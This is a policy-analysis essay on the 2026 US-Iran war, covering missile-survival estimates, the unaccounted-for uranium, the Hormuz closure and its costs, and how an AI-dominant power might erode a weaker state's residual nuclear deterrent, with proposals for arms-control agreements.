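Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025, after which Iran accepted a ceasefire. The second campaign, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. An Israeli air strike that day killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and wounded his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a Pentagon report to Congress, gives the main aim as destroying Iran's ability to project military power in the region.

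The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. In June American aircraft struck again because Trump was unhappy with the negotiations, and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Less than two weeks later they paused another round of strikes, according to *US and Iran pause strikes but disagree over next steps on talks* (Gambrell and Boak, 2026). The truce collapsed on 8 July, and Trump reimposed the blockade the following week. He also threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran resumed talks, according to *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade* (Tan, 2026).

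The war then settled into a stalemate. The United States kept up the blockade and occasionally launched air strikes, while Iran attacked American bases and, by most accounts, merchant ships. On 22 November Egypt's foreign minister still thought a deal based on the June memorandum was possible, according to The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026). A week later American forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that they said was about to lay mines.

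### What AI did in the American campaign

The American military has confirmed that it used AI but has said little about the results. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven, the military's main targeting software, used Anthropic's model Claude to suggest targets and rank them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that month that AI tools were doing work in seconds that used to take hours or days, and that people made every decision to fire.

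The pace of the bombing is consistent with this. According to Mint, American strikes had hit more than 10,000 military targets by 25 March, or nearly 400 a day. But aircraft, munitions and years of spying also made that pace possible, and nobody outside the military can tell how many missile launchers AI helped to find. Faster analysis does not help when the records are wrong. On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people by Iran's count. *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary American inquiry held US forces responsible and blamed outdated target data.

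### How many missiles survived

Most public estimates come from unnamed officials, and they don't all count the same thing. *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed* (Stewart, Ali et al., 2026) separates missiles that American intelligence was sure had been destroyed from those probably damaged or buried. A CNN estimate, summarised in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026), counted buried launchers as intact. CBS News' *Iran's military more capable than Trump administration is publicly acknowledging, sources say* describes the situation when the ceasefire began. The Israeli site Ynet relayed estimates from *The Wall Street Journal* in April and *The New York Times* in May. Trump gave a much lower figure in a television interview, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says*. The most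 recent estimate, also from *The Wall Street Journal*, appears in Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 March | Stewart and colleagues | a third of missiles certainly destroyed; another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried |
| 3 April | Kogan | about half of launchers intact, including buried ones |
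| Early April | CBS News | about half of missiles and launchers intact |
| April | Ynet | over 1,000 of about 2,500 medium-range missiles left |
| May | Ynet | about 70% of missiles and mobile launchers left |
| 5 June | The Jerusalem Post | "maybe 21%, 22%" of missiles left (Trump) |
| 15 November | Hindustan Times | 1,500–2,500 missiles, some built since the spring |

The estimates from March to May conflict less than they seem to. In March, about a third of the missiles were probably untouched, and it was unclear whether another third had survived. If half of that uncertain third survived, Iran kept about half its arsenal, as CBS reported. If nearly all of it did, Iran kept about two-thirds, close to the May figure. Bombing had blocked many tunnel entrances without destroying what was inside, and Iran spent the ceasefire clearing them. By May it had regained access to about 90% of its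 underground missile sites, according to the estimate in Ynet.

Trump's figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The heavy bombing stopped in April, so the arsenal could hardly have fallen from 70% to about 21% between May and early June. On 9 March he had also said that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He may have seen non-public intelligence, but he has published no support for either claim.

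The November figures have a different problem, which is that they imply a larger pre-war stockpile than was estimated. World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Iran had launched more than 2,200 missiles since February. Adding the 1,500 it still had at the lowest estimate, and subtracting the 425 or so it could have built at the reported maximum of 50 a month, gives a pre-war stockpile of nearly 3,300, even if American and Israeli bombs had destroyed none. But Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, says that 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the estimated pre-war stockpile, which would therefore be below 3,000. Either the pre-war estimate was too low or some of the figures include shorter-range missiles that others leave out. Jim Lamson, who used to analyse Iran's military for the CIA, said such estimates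 can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

Even on the cautious estimates, the search for launchers went far better than in Iraq in 1991, when nobody could confirm the destruction of a single mobile launcher. Ynet reported in April that strikes had destroyed, damaged or trapped more than half of Iran's launchers. But each of Iran's missiles had roughly a 50% chance of surviving, ten times the 5% assumed in the worked example. The attackers could not establish how many missiles Iran had started with, so they could not know how many they had missed.

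### The missing uranium

Iran's enriched uranium has been even harder to account for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, last recorded 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not verify the material's location or condition. It also could not account for about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

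Much of the material may never have moved. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran stored uranium enriched to 60% in tunnels at Isfahan, and that satellite images show vehicles near the entrance. The images do not show what the vehicles are carrying. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

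Because of the attack, the searchers lost their best source of information. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Since then, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and accused its enemies of using the inspectors' findings to justify the attacks. American and Israeli intelligence may know more than the IAEA does, but the State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests they don't know everything they want to. The offer also fits earlier searches, in which informers often found what sensors had missed.

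The uranium gives Iran only some of the uncertainty that Avery Goldstein thought could protect a weak nuclear state, because Iran would still have to turn the material into a weapon without being noticed. So far, the uncertainty has also given its enemies a reason to attack, since preventing an Iranian bomb was one of the war's declared aims.

### Who gave the orders after Khamenei

Iran had spent twenty years preparing to fight without its leaders. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls most of Iran's missiles, adopted a decentralised system of command called "mosaic defence". *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) describes it as designed to survive a decapitation strike like the one that opened the war. Local commanders kept firing without hearing from Tehran, as the system allowed them to do.

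This had a drawback, as did the delegated launch authority discussed earlier. In the first days of the war, a strike hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the government had not chosen the strike and that military units were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. Because the weapons were conventional, the result was an embarrassment. An officer with the same freedom and a nuclear weapon could have started a much larger war with a mediator.

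Killing Khamenei may also have made his successors more willing to retaliate. A former CIA analyst writing in War on the Rocks argues that Khamenei was a restraining influence, who accepted a way out of the crisis after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani and again after the war of 2025. The analyst thinks the men around Khamenei's son see themselves as "dead men walking" and have concluded that caution got the old leader killed. This is an inference from their behaviour, since Iran's leaders don't publish their deliberations, and the analyst admits that such work is "more art than science". It fits the longer fighting in 2026, when Iran was still at war after nine months, having stopped after 12 days in 2025.

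Iran is nevertheless weak evidence of how a state would retaliate with nobody left to give orders. An interim council took over the day after Khamenei's death, and a functioning government later negotiated the ceasefire and the memorandum. The mosaic only had to sustain the retaliation through a few confused days, and the leadership was never completely destroyed. An order to fire a conventional missile at an air base is also much easier to give, or to carry out alone, than an order to fire a nuclear one.

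### How much got through

Iran's missile and drone attacks declined quickly but continued every day. By 27 March they had fallen by about 90% since the start of the war, according to a Pentagon official cited by Stewart and colleagues. The bombing of launchers and tunnels probably explains much of the decline, although Iran may also have been saving missiles for a long war.

Missiles rarely reached their targets, but drones did somewhat better. After the first four days, the Emirates' defence ministry said it had detected 186 ballistic missiles, of which one had landed in the country, and 812 drones, of which 57 had, or about one in 14. These are one government's figures for its own defences, from a period when it still had plenty of interceptors. Officials say that Iran has since become better at choosing targets and at combining drones with missiles, and the United States has moved some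 equipment from the Gulf to Israel, which it considers safer.

Suppose Iran had owned 20 nuclear missiles and half of them had survived. If those had got through at the Emirati rate of one in 186, the chance of at least one arriving would have been only about 5%. At the 20% rate used in the worked example, it would have been 89%. High survival therefore helps little against very good defences. But Iran's medium-range missiles are slower than intercontinental ones, and the Gulf states had packed some of the world's densest missile defences around a few cities and bases.

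Iran managed much less at long range. In March it fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, an American and British base about 3,800 kilometres away in the Indian Ocean. Analysts had thought its missiles could fly only about 2,000 kilometres. One of the two failed in flight, and an American interceptor stopped the other.

### Data centres, bases and money

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and another damaged one in Bahrain by exploding nearby. Some banks and apps in the region lost service. Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, which restored many services fairly quickly, but at the end of April it still expected that restoring normal operations would take several months. A few cheap drones had put expensive computers out of use for much longer than a typical cable cut does, which supports the argument that computing centres are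 easy to sabotage. However, these centres served business customers near Iran, so the attack is weak evidence of how well the United States could protect the centres at home that train its most advanced models.

American losses were small for a war of this size. By 30 June the war had killed 14 American service members, seven of them in action, and wounded 417 in action, according to the Lead Inspector General. Iranian strikes also did about $184 million of damage to American diplomatic buildings in four countries. *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* (Froman 2026) reports 21 American dead by October. Estimates of Iran's dead range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

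The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $33.4 billion by 29 June, excluding repairs to its bases. Of this, $22.3 billion was for munitions used to attack Iran and shoot down its missiles, $7.4 billion for operations and $3.7 billion for lost equipment. Only the lost equipment, about a ninth of the total, was anything like damage that Iran had inflicted. The whole sum is roughly 0.1% of a year's American economic output, far below any plausible damage threshold. The shortage of interceptors may matter more than the money. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the war used up Patriot and THAAD interceptors that the United States would need in a conflict with China.

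### Hormuz

Iran did far more harm by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. It began requiring ships to get permits and threatened those that sailed without one. The effect has lasted much longer than the bombing. *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that traffic was near a standstill in mid-August. In October a British maritime monitoring office received reports of more than 30 attacks on shipping, the most in any month of the war, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks on Gulf shipping rise*.

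Estimates of how many ships still cross the strait vary by source. In 2025 the average was about 138 a day. Between 22 and 25 November the US Navy helped about 32 a day to cross, less than a quarter of that average, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). A tracking service that counts only ships with their transponders switched on found about 5 a day, or 6% of normal. This figure is probably too low, because many captains switch their transponders off to avoid attack. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reported US Central Command's claim that more than 4,000 ships carrying 2 billion barrels of crude have crossed under its protection in recent months.

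Iran has achieved this without sinking many ships. Unidentified projectiles or other weapons struck 17 tankers in the strait between 1 and 26 November, and most of those in the published reports stayed afloat. Maritime monitors have not formally blamed Iran for each attack, although its forces claim control of the strait and say that ships without permission "will certainly encounter an incident". Unlike an anonymous saboteur, Iran has told its enemy what it wants and why the ships are being hit.

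Much of the harm fell on countries that had not attacked Iran. Egypt's foreign minister says the Suez Canal lost $20 billion in revenue. But fuel prices also rose in the United States, and Froman links this to Trump's decision in October to let Russia sell millions of barrels of diesel. Higher fuel prices put pressure on Washington through its own voters. This pressure was stronger than that from Iran's threats against Gulf cables, which depended on Washington caring about its allies.

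### What Iran's retaliation achieved

Iran's threat to retaliate did not prevent the attack, mainly because the attackers did not take its most damaging part, the closure of Hormuz, seriously enough. American planners had regarded a closure as a danger for decades, but two officials familiar with the planning said that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to do it, according to a report that Shuker and Milburn cite. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the risk "took a while for them to understand". Iran's restraint in earlier crises probably encouraged the mistake. Khamenei had repeatedly accepted a ceasefire, which protected his country at the time but gave his enemies reason to expect that he would do so again.

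The threat worked better once the war had begun and Iran had shown what it would do. Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb Iran's power and water systems but largely held back. Iran had promised to respond by attacking the same systems in the Gulf states, which depend heavily on them and privately pleaded with Trump not to escalate, according to the former CIA analyst in War on the Rocks. This looks like deterrence by punishment, although Trump may also have had legal or political reasons to hold back, or may have wanted to keep the threat for later.

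Retaliation also lengthened the war and affected the terms on offer. The White House had expected a campaign of a few weeks, but in June it signed a memorandum with a government whose leader it had helped to kill. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues that the blockade won't force Iran to yield as long as Iran can keep oil prices high. Shuker and Milburn go further, writing that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". That was already too strong when it appeared on 14 July, six days after the truce collapsed and the day Trump reimposed the blockade. Iran has denied the United States a settlement that Washington likes, but it has not got its ports reopened.

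The American government says it won the war. In November the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it a "historic military victory", and Trump said "We won", though he added that he wanted a total victory and not a 93% one, according to NDTV's *Trump Claimed US 'Destroyed' Iran's Weapons. It Still Has 2,500 Missiles*. Considerable evidence supports this claim. Central Command said in March that it had sunk 92% of the Iranian navy's large ships. Iran makes missiles at about half its pre-war rate, mostly from stored parts, and its economy is under blockade. Froman, who criticises the war's strategic results, accepts that it achieved much of what the administration set out to do.

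Both assessments can be right, because they measure different things. The United States wanted to destroy Iranian forces and destroyed many of them. Iran needed only enough missiles, drones and mines to frighten shipowners and insurers, and that took a small part of what it had. To judge residual retaliation, it is therefore more useful to know how much of its arsenal the weaker state needs than what share of it survives.

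### How far the comparison carries

The United States had limited aims. Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow their government, but neither sent an army to do it. Higher fuel prices and 21 deaths could influence a war with such limited aims. They would matter much less to a government that believed it was removing its last serious rival, as some Soviet leaders believed about China in 1969.

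Iran also had no nuclear weapon. The attackers knew they could tolerate half of its missiles surviving, because each could do only modest damage. Against a nuclear force, they would have had to destroy a far larger share of the missiles, and would probably have prepared for longer, used more powerful weapons or not attacked at all. Iran's survival rate of about one half is therefore a poor guide to what share of nuclear missiles would survive a disarming strike.

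Nearly everything Iran hit was close to home. The bases, tankers and data centres were mostly within a few hundred kilometres of its coast, and the strait runs along that coast. Few weaker states have comparable targets within reach. Iran's only known missile attack on an American base much further away failed, and no missiles reached the United States. The Americans did remove B-1 bombers from an air base in England because of a possible terrorist attack linked to Iran, but no attack took place.

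The American lead also fell far short of AI dominance. AI helped the United States choose targets faster, but the military still ran short of interceptors, which people and ordinary factories had to build. It also could not keep the tunnels shut, and satellite images showed Iran clearing the blocked entrances during the ceasefire and regaining access to the missiles inside. A power that watched every entrance continuously and had enough cheap munitions could have bombed each one again whenever Iran cleared it.

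## How a dominant power could get round threats that survive

The United States attacked Iran openly, which gave Iran an obvious occasion to retaliate. An AI-dominant power could be more patient. If a rival still had a few hidden nuclear weapons, the dominant power could leave them alone and get much of what it wanted in ways the weapons would not prevent. It could make small demands, do damage it could deny, grow far richer than the rival, or wait for its own defences to improve.

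### Demands too small to fight over

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts between pre-nuclear powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one when its own survival is at stake, but probably not over a tariff or fishing waters. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) discusses the related idea that nuclear weapons prevent all-out war but make low-level conflict between their owners more likely.

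In the earlier example, an 80% chance of retaliation with 20 hidden weapons gave the dominant power an expected loss of about 10, enough to deter an invasion worth 5. Suppose the power divides the same prize into ten demands worth 0.5 each. The table shows how many of the demands would be worth making.

| Chance that the weaker state retaliates | Demands worth making | Total gain | Expected loss |
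| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every demand | 10 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 1% for the first demand, doubling each time | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 80% for one demand and 1% for the rest; the dominant power knows which one | 9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| The same, but the dominant power does not know which one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state that judges each demand separately loses everything, and the dominant power runs only about an eighth of the risk it would run by invading. If the state becomes more willing to retaliate with each concession, the dominant power stops after two demands, because the third would bring an expected loss of 0.52 for a gain of 0.5. If the dominant power doesn't know which demand is the dangerous one, even the first brings an expected loss of 1.2, so it makes none.

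Real governments are probably closest to this last case. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* lists small steps among the ways a state might overcome a nuclear deterrent, but says it is very hard to predict "at what point a demand stops being sub-nuclear". Leaders may not know their own limit in advance. They may tolerate a great deal of harm and then react violently to something minor that threatens their hold on power or their personal honour.

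A weaker state might therefore do better to keep its limits vague. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that an explicit red line lets an opponent go right up to it safely. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. But a dominant power might cross a vague line by mistake, thinking it was making just another small demand.

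AI could help the dominant power predict what would provoke its rival to retaliate, or persuade the rival's leaders to tolerate more before retaliating. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on a leader without AI advisers, but much less well on one whose own AI checks the arguments. This would favour states with AI they can trust. Prediction seems harder than persuasion. Fearon observes that there is no real test data on events such as nuclear escalation, so even a government with much better forecasts would struggle to tell that they were better.

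### Pressure that nobody admits to

The dominant power could also weaken its rival without demanding anything. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* describes deniable, automated attacks on the rival's industry, economic growth and military research. If these attacks cut the rival's growth from 3% to 1% a year, its economy would be about a third smaller after 20 years than it would have been otherwise, although no single attack would have seemed worth a war.

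Anonymous punishment deters poorly, but this hardly matters to a dominant power that wants to weaken its rival rather than change the rival's policy. Mueller thinks limited or ambiguous attacks below some level almost certainly carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure where that level lies.

The weaker state's best reply to sabotage is probably sabotage of its own, such as cyberattacks or cable cuts, which it can threaten more credibly than nuclear retaliation. It could also announce that it will respond to the total damage, not only to single incidents. But it would first have to distinguish sabotage from accidents, which would be harder for a state with worse AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already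 compromised its systems.

### Outgrowing a rival

The United States outlasted the Soviet Union without defeating it in a war. Its larger economy let it sustain an arms race whose cost contributed to the Soviet collapse. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up, but they could not stop its economic decline or keep its republics from leaving. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* expects Russia to face a similar danger if the United States and China fill their territory with factories that can build more factories. Russia would lose the influence it gets from oil and other exports, and would have little left except nuclear threats.

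Even a very large economic lead does not always make a weaker state obey. North Korea has kept its weapons through decades of poverty and isolation, although the economies of the United States and South Korea together are more than a thousand times the size of its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. If America grew by 20% a year and Russia by 3%, that ratio would take nearly 28 years to reach a thousand to one. AI might produce much faster growth than that, but America would still only gain the kind of lead over Russia that it and South Korea already have over North Korea.

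Growth also wouldn't reduce the number of people killed if the dominant power lost a city, though the city would be a smaller share of its economy. Outgrowing a rival therefore works mainly by making it relatively poorer, more dependent on others and perhaps less stable at home. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food, which gives China influence over it. A weaker state's best protection would be a government that can survive relative poverty and a partner willing to share advanced AI, although that partner might also want obedience.

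### Waiting for better defences

A dominant power may later be able to stop the last of its rival's weapons, even if it can't today. Suppose its defences improve, cutting the share of launched weapons that get through from 20% to 5%. Leaving common-mode failure aside, the chance that at least one of the 20 hidden weapons arrives falls from 18% to about 5%. To get back to 18%, the weaker state would need 80 hidden weapons. If the defences took five years to improve, it would have to enlarge its hidden force by about 32% a year while the dominant power was searching for it.

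The weaker state would also lack a clear moment to object. Delaney notes that a country could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single step prompts its rivals to intervene. It could add interceptors the same way, since no state would go to war over another hundred satellites. The weaker state could instead try to develop a means of retaliation that the new defences do not cover, but that took even Russia decades.

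### Do deterrents only buy time?

According to *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike*, nuclear deterrence has lasted partly because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear-powered submarines in service, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI could create such gaps by letting the leading power automate military research and move years or decades ahead.

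In this account, a surviving deterrent makes an attack too risky for the moment. A state with its own AI can use the delay to build better ways to retaliate, which delay an attack further, and it can repeat this until progress slows down. A state without AI can do little with the delay. The essay concludes that China could probably keep its deterrent, that Russia's would eventually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with chips and models, and that the smaller nuclear powers are the easiest to overcome.

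History only partly supports the idea that a gap leads to an attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a first strike, and that they did not want another war or the blame for starting one. The American arsenal was also small then, so this is weaker evidence about a dominant power that could expect to win quickly.

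The argument also depends on how quickly AI research can be turned into working weapons. Fearon expects delays even if AI produces brilliant ideas, because people still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train forces to use the weapons. Organisations often disagree about these decisions, and he thinks success may depend more on how well a country is governed than on its AI. Such delays would give the weaker state more time, though it would face similar delays itself. They would offer little protection against a breakthrough that required only software.

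It is also unclear whether an AI lead would last. Bracken writes that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or find something better. But TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that a country whose AI automates AI research might widen its lead. Both could be true if followers keep up until the leader automates its research and then fall behind. Delaney argues that the gap between the two sides matters, not the date on which the leader crosses some threshold. A follower that always stays a few months behind may never be in danger.

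A follower might keep the gap small by stealing. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, and Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans develop AGI first and then put it to use faster than they do. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the whole model. But Delaney points out that China might still be unable to compete because it has less computing power. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run roughly a tenth as many copies, and it would have to steal again whenever the leader made a better model.

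Stealing an AI model would help a weaker state more with its deterrent than with its economy. A few copies of a good model could advise its leaders, look for weaknesses in its networks and help plan its defences, whereas matching the dominant power's industrial growth would take millions of copies. The essay may therefore be too pessimistic about states with few computers. Its claim that a fixed arsenal loses value as the other side improves is more convincing, since modest progress in missile defence cut the chance of a hit from 18% to 5% in the example above.

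### What could go wrong if states rely on residual threats

Many measures that protect a threatened arsenal make accidents more likely. Two examples are delegating launch authority and automating it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy adds driving mobile launchers faster and communicating with them less.

If residual threats seemed to work, more states would want them. Fearon worries that AI will also make dangerous weapons easier for governments, armed groups and individuals to acquire. If each nuclear-armed state had a 0.1% chance each year of using a weapon by accident or without authorization, the chance of at least one such use within 20 years would be about 16% with nine nuclear-armed states and about 33% with 20. The second figure doesn't include the risk from any new disputes that the additional arsenals might bring.

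The dominant power would have a reason to attack before its rival was ready. If it expected to lose 3 by attacking now and 8 by attacking in three years, after the rival had hidden more weapons, a gain of 5 from conquest would exceed its losses only if it attacked now. Mueller notes that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to preserve its advantage.

Both sides would normally do better to make a deal than to fight. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney uses Fearon's 1995 argument to explain why they might fail to reach one. States have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Hidden weapons make both problems worse. The weaker state can't prove what it has without exposing it, and it can't easily prove that it has stopped building more. The dominant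 power can't convincingly promise to leave its rival alone once it is strong enough to do as it likes.

Fearon nevertheless thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because nobody could test it and few leaders would see enough to gain. He worries more about a crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire.

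Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, blames the danger mainly on a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are, and thinks a faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter, expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which would be hard to get from states that rely on secrecy for their last defence.

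### The case for leaving the leader vulnerable

The difficulty of escaping retaliation makes Fearon more hopeful. If the winner of the AI race can't safely invade or blackmail a nuclear power over its vital interests, losing the race is much less frightening, and other countries have less reason to panic or attack. The winner would also be restrained by its own vulnerability. Fearon remarks that if AI gave its owner unlimited power, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

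A weaker state can restrain a dominant power in this way even if it couldn't win a war. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes a country almost certain to achieve its aims, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. A few surviving weapons might leave the leader with only a decisive advantage. The leader might then prefer to trade and get richer, since a war would divert resources from its growth and put some of its cities at risk.

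This is a good argument against conquest but a weaker one against the slower methods, which a vulnerable leader can also use. It also holds only if the leader knows it is vulnerable. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what governments believe AI can do, and a government that wrongly trusted its missile shield would not feel restrained.

### What an agreement could offer

Under an agreement, the weaker state might accept limits on smuggled weapons and automated launch in return for limits on the dominant power's missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers exposed to each other's missiles. The dominant power would face fewer accidents, and the weaker state would have less reason to keep adding hidden weapons. Inspectors could count interceptors and satellites, but they could not easily tell whether software had become better at finding submarines.

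Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, think AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, and inspectors close enough to tell them apart would see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that make military AI recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Brundage would make access to the newest chips depend on independent audits, with larger penalties for worse violations. Both schemes would give the leading countries control over who gets the technology, so a weaker state would need some assurance that they would not use that control to keep it weak.

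Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs that supporters of an AI race have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They intend only the ranking, and they reject it because they think the risks make racing a bad choice even for the winner. Taken literally, though, the numbers show how much verification an agreement would need. Suppose a cheater gets 4 if nobody notices and 2 if its rival finds out in time to race as well. Cheating is then better than holding back only if the chance of detection is below 50%. Inspections would have to be more reliable if a country expected more power from winning. If racing alone were worth 10, for example, detection would have to be about 88% likely to make cheating unattractive.

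Promises of restraint are even harder to verify, because the leader would keep or break them only after it had won. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that safeguard. He doubts that it would limit itself this much. A weaker state would have the best chance of getting such a commitment while its existing deterrent still worked, because each improvement in the leader's defences would give the leader less reason to bargain.
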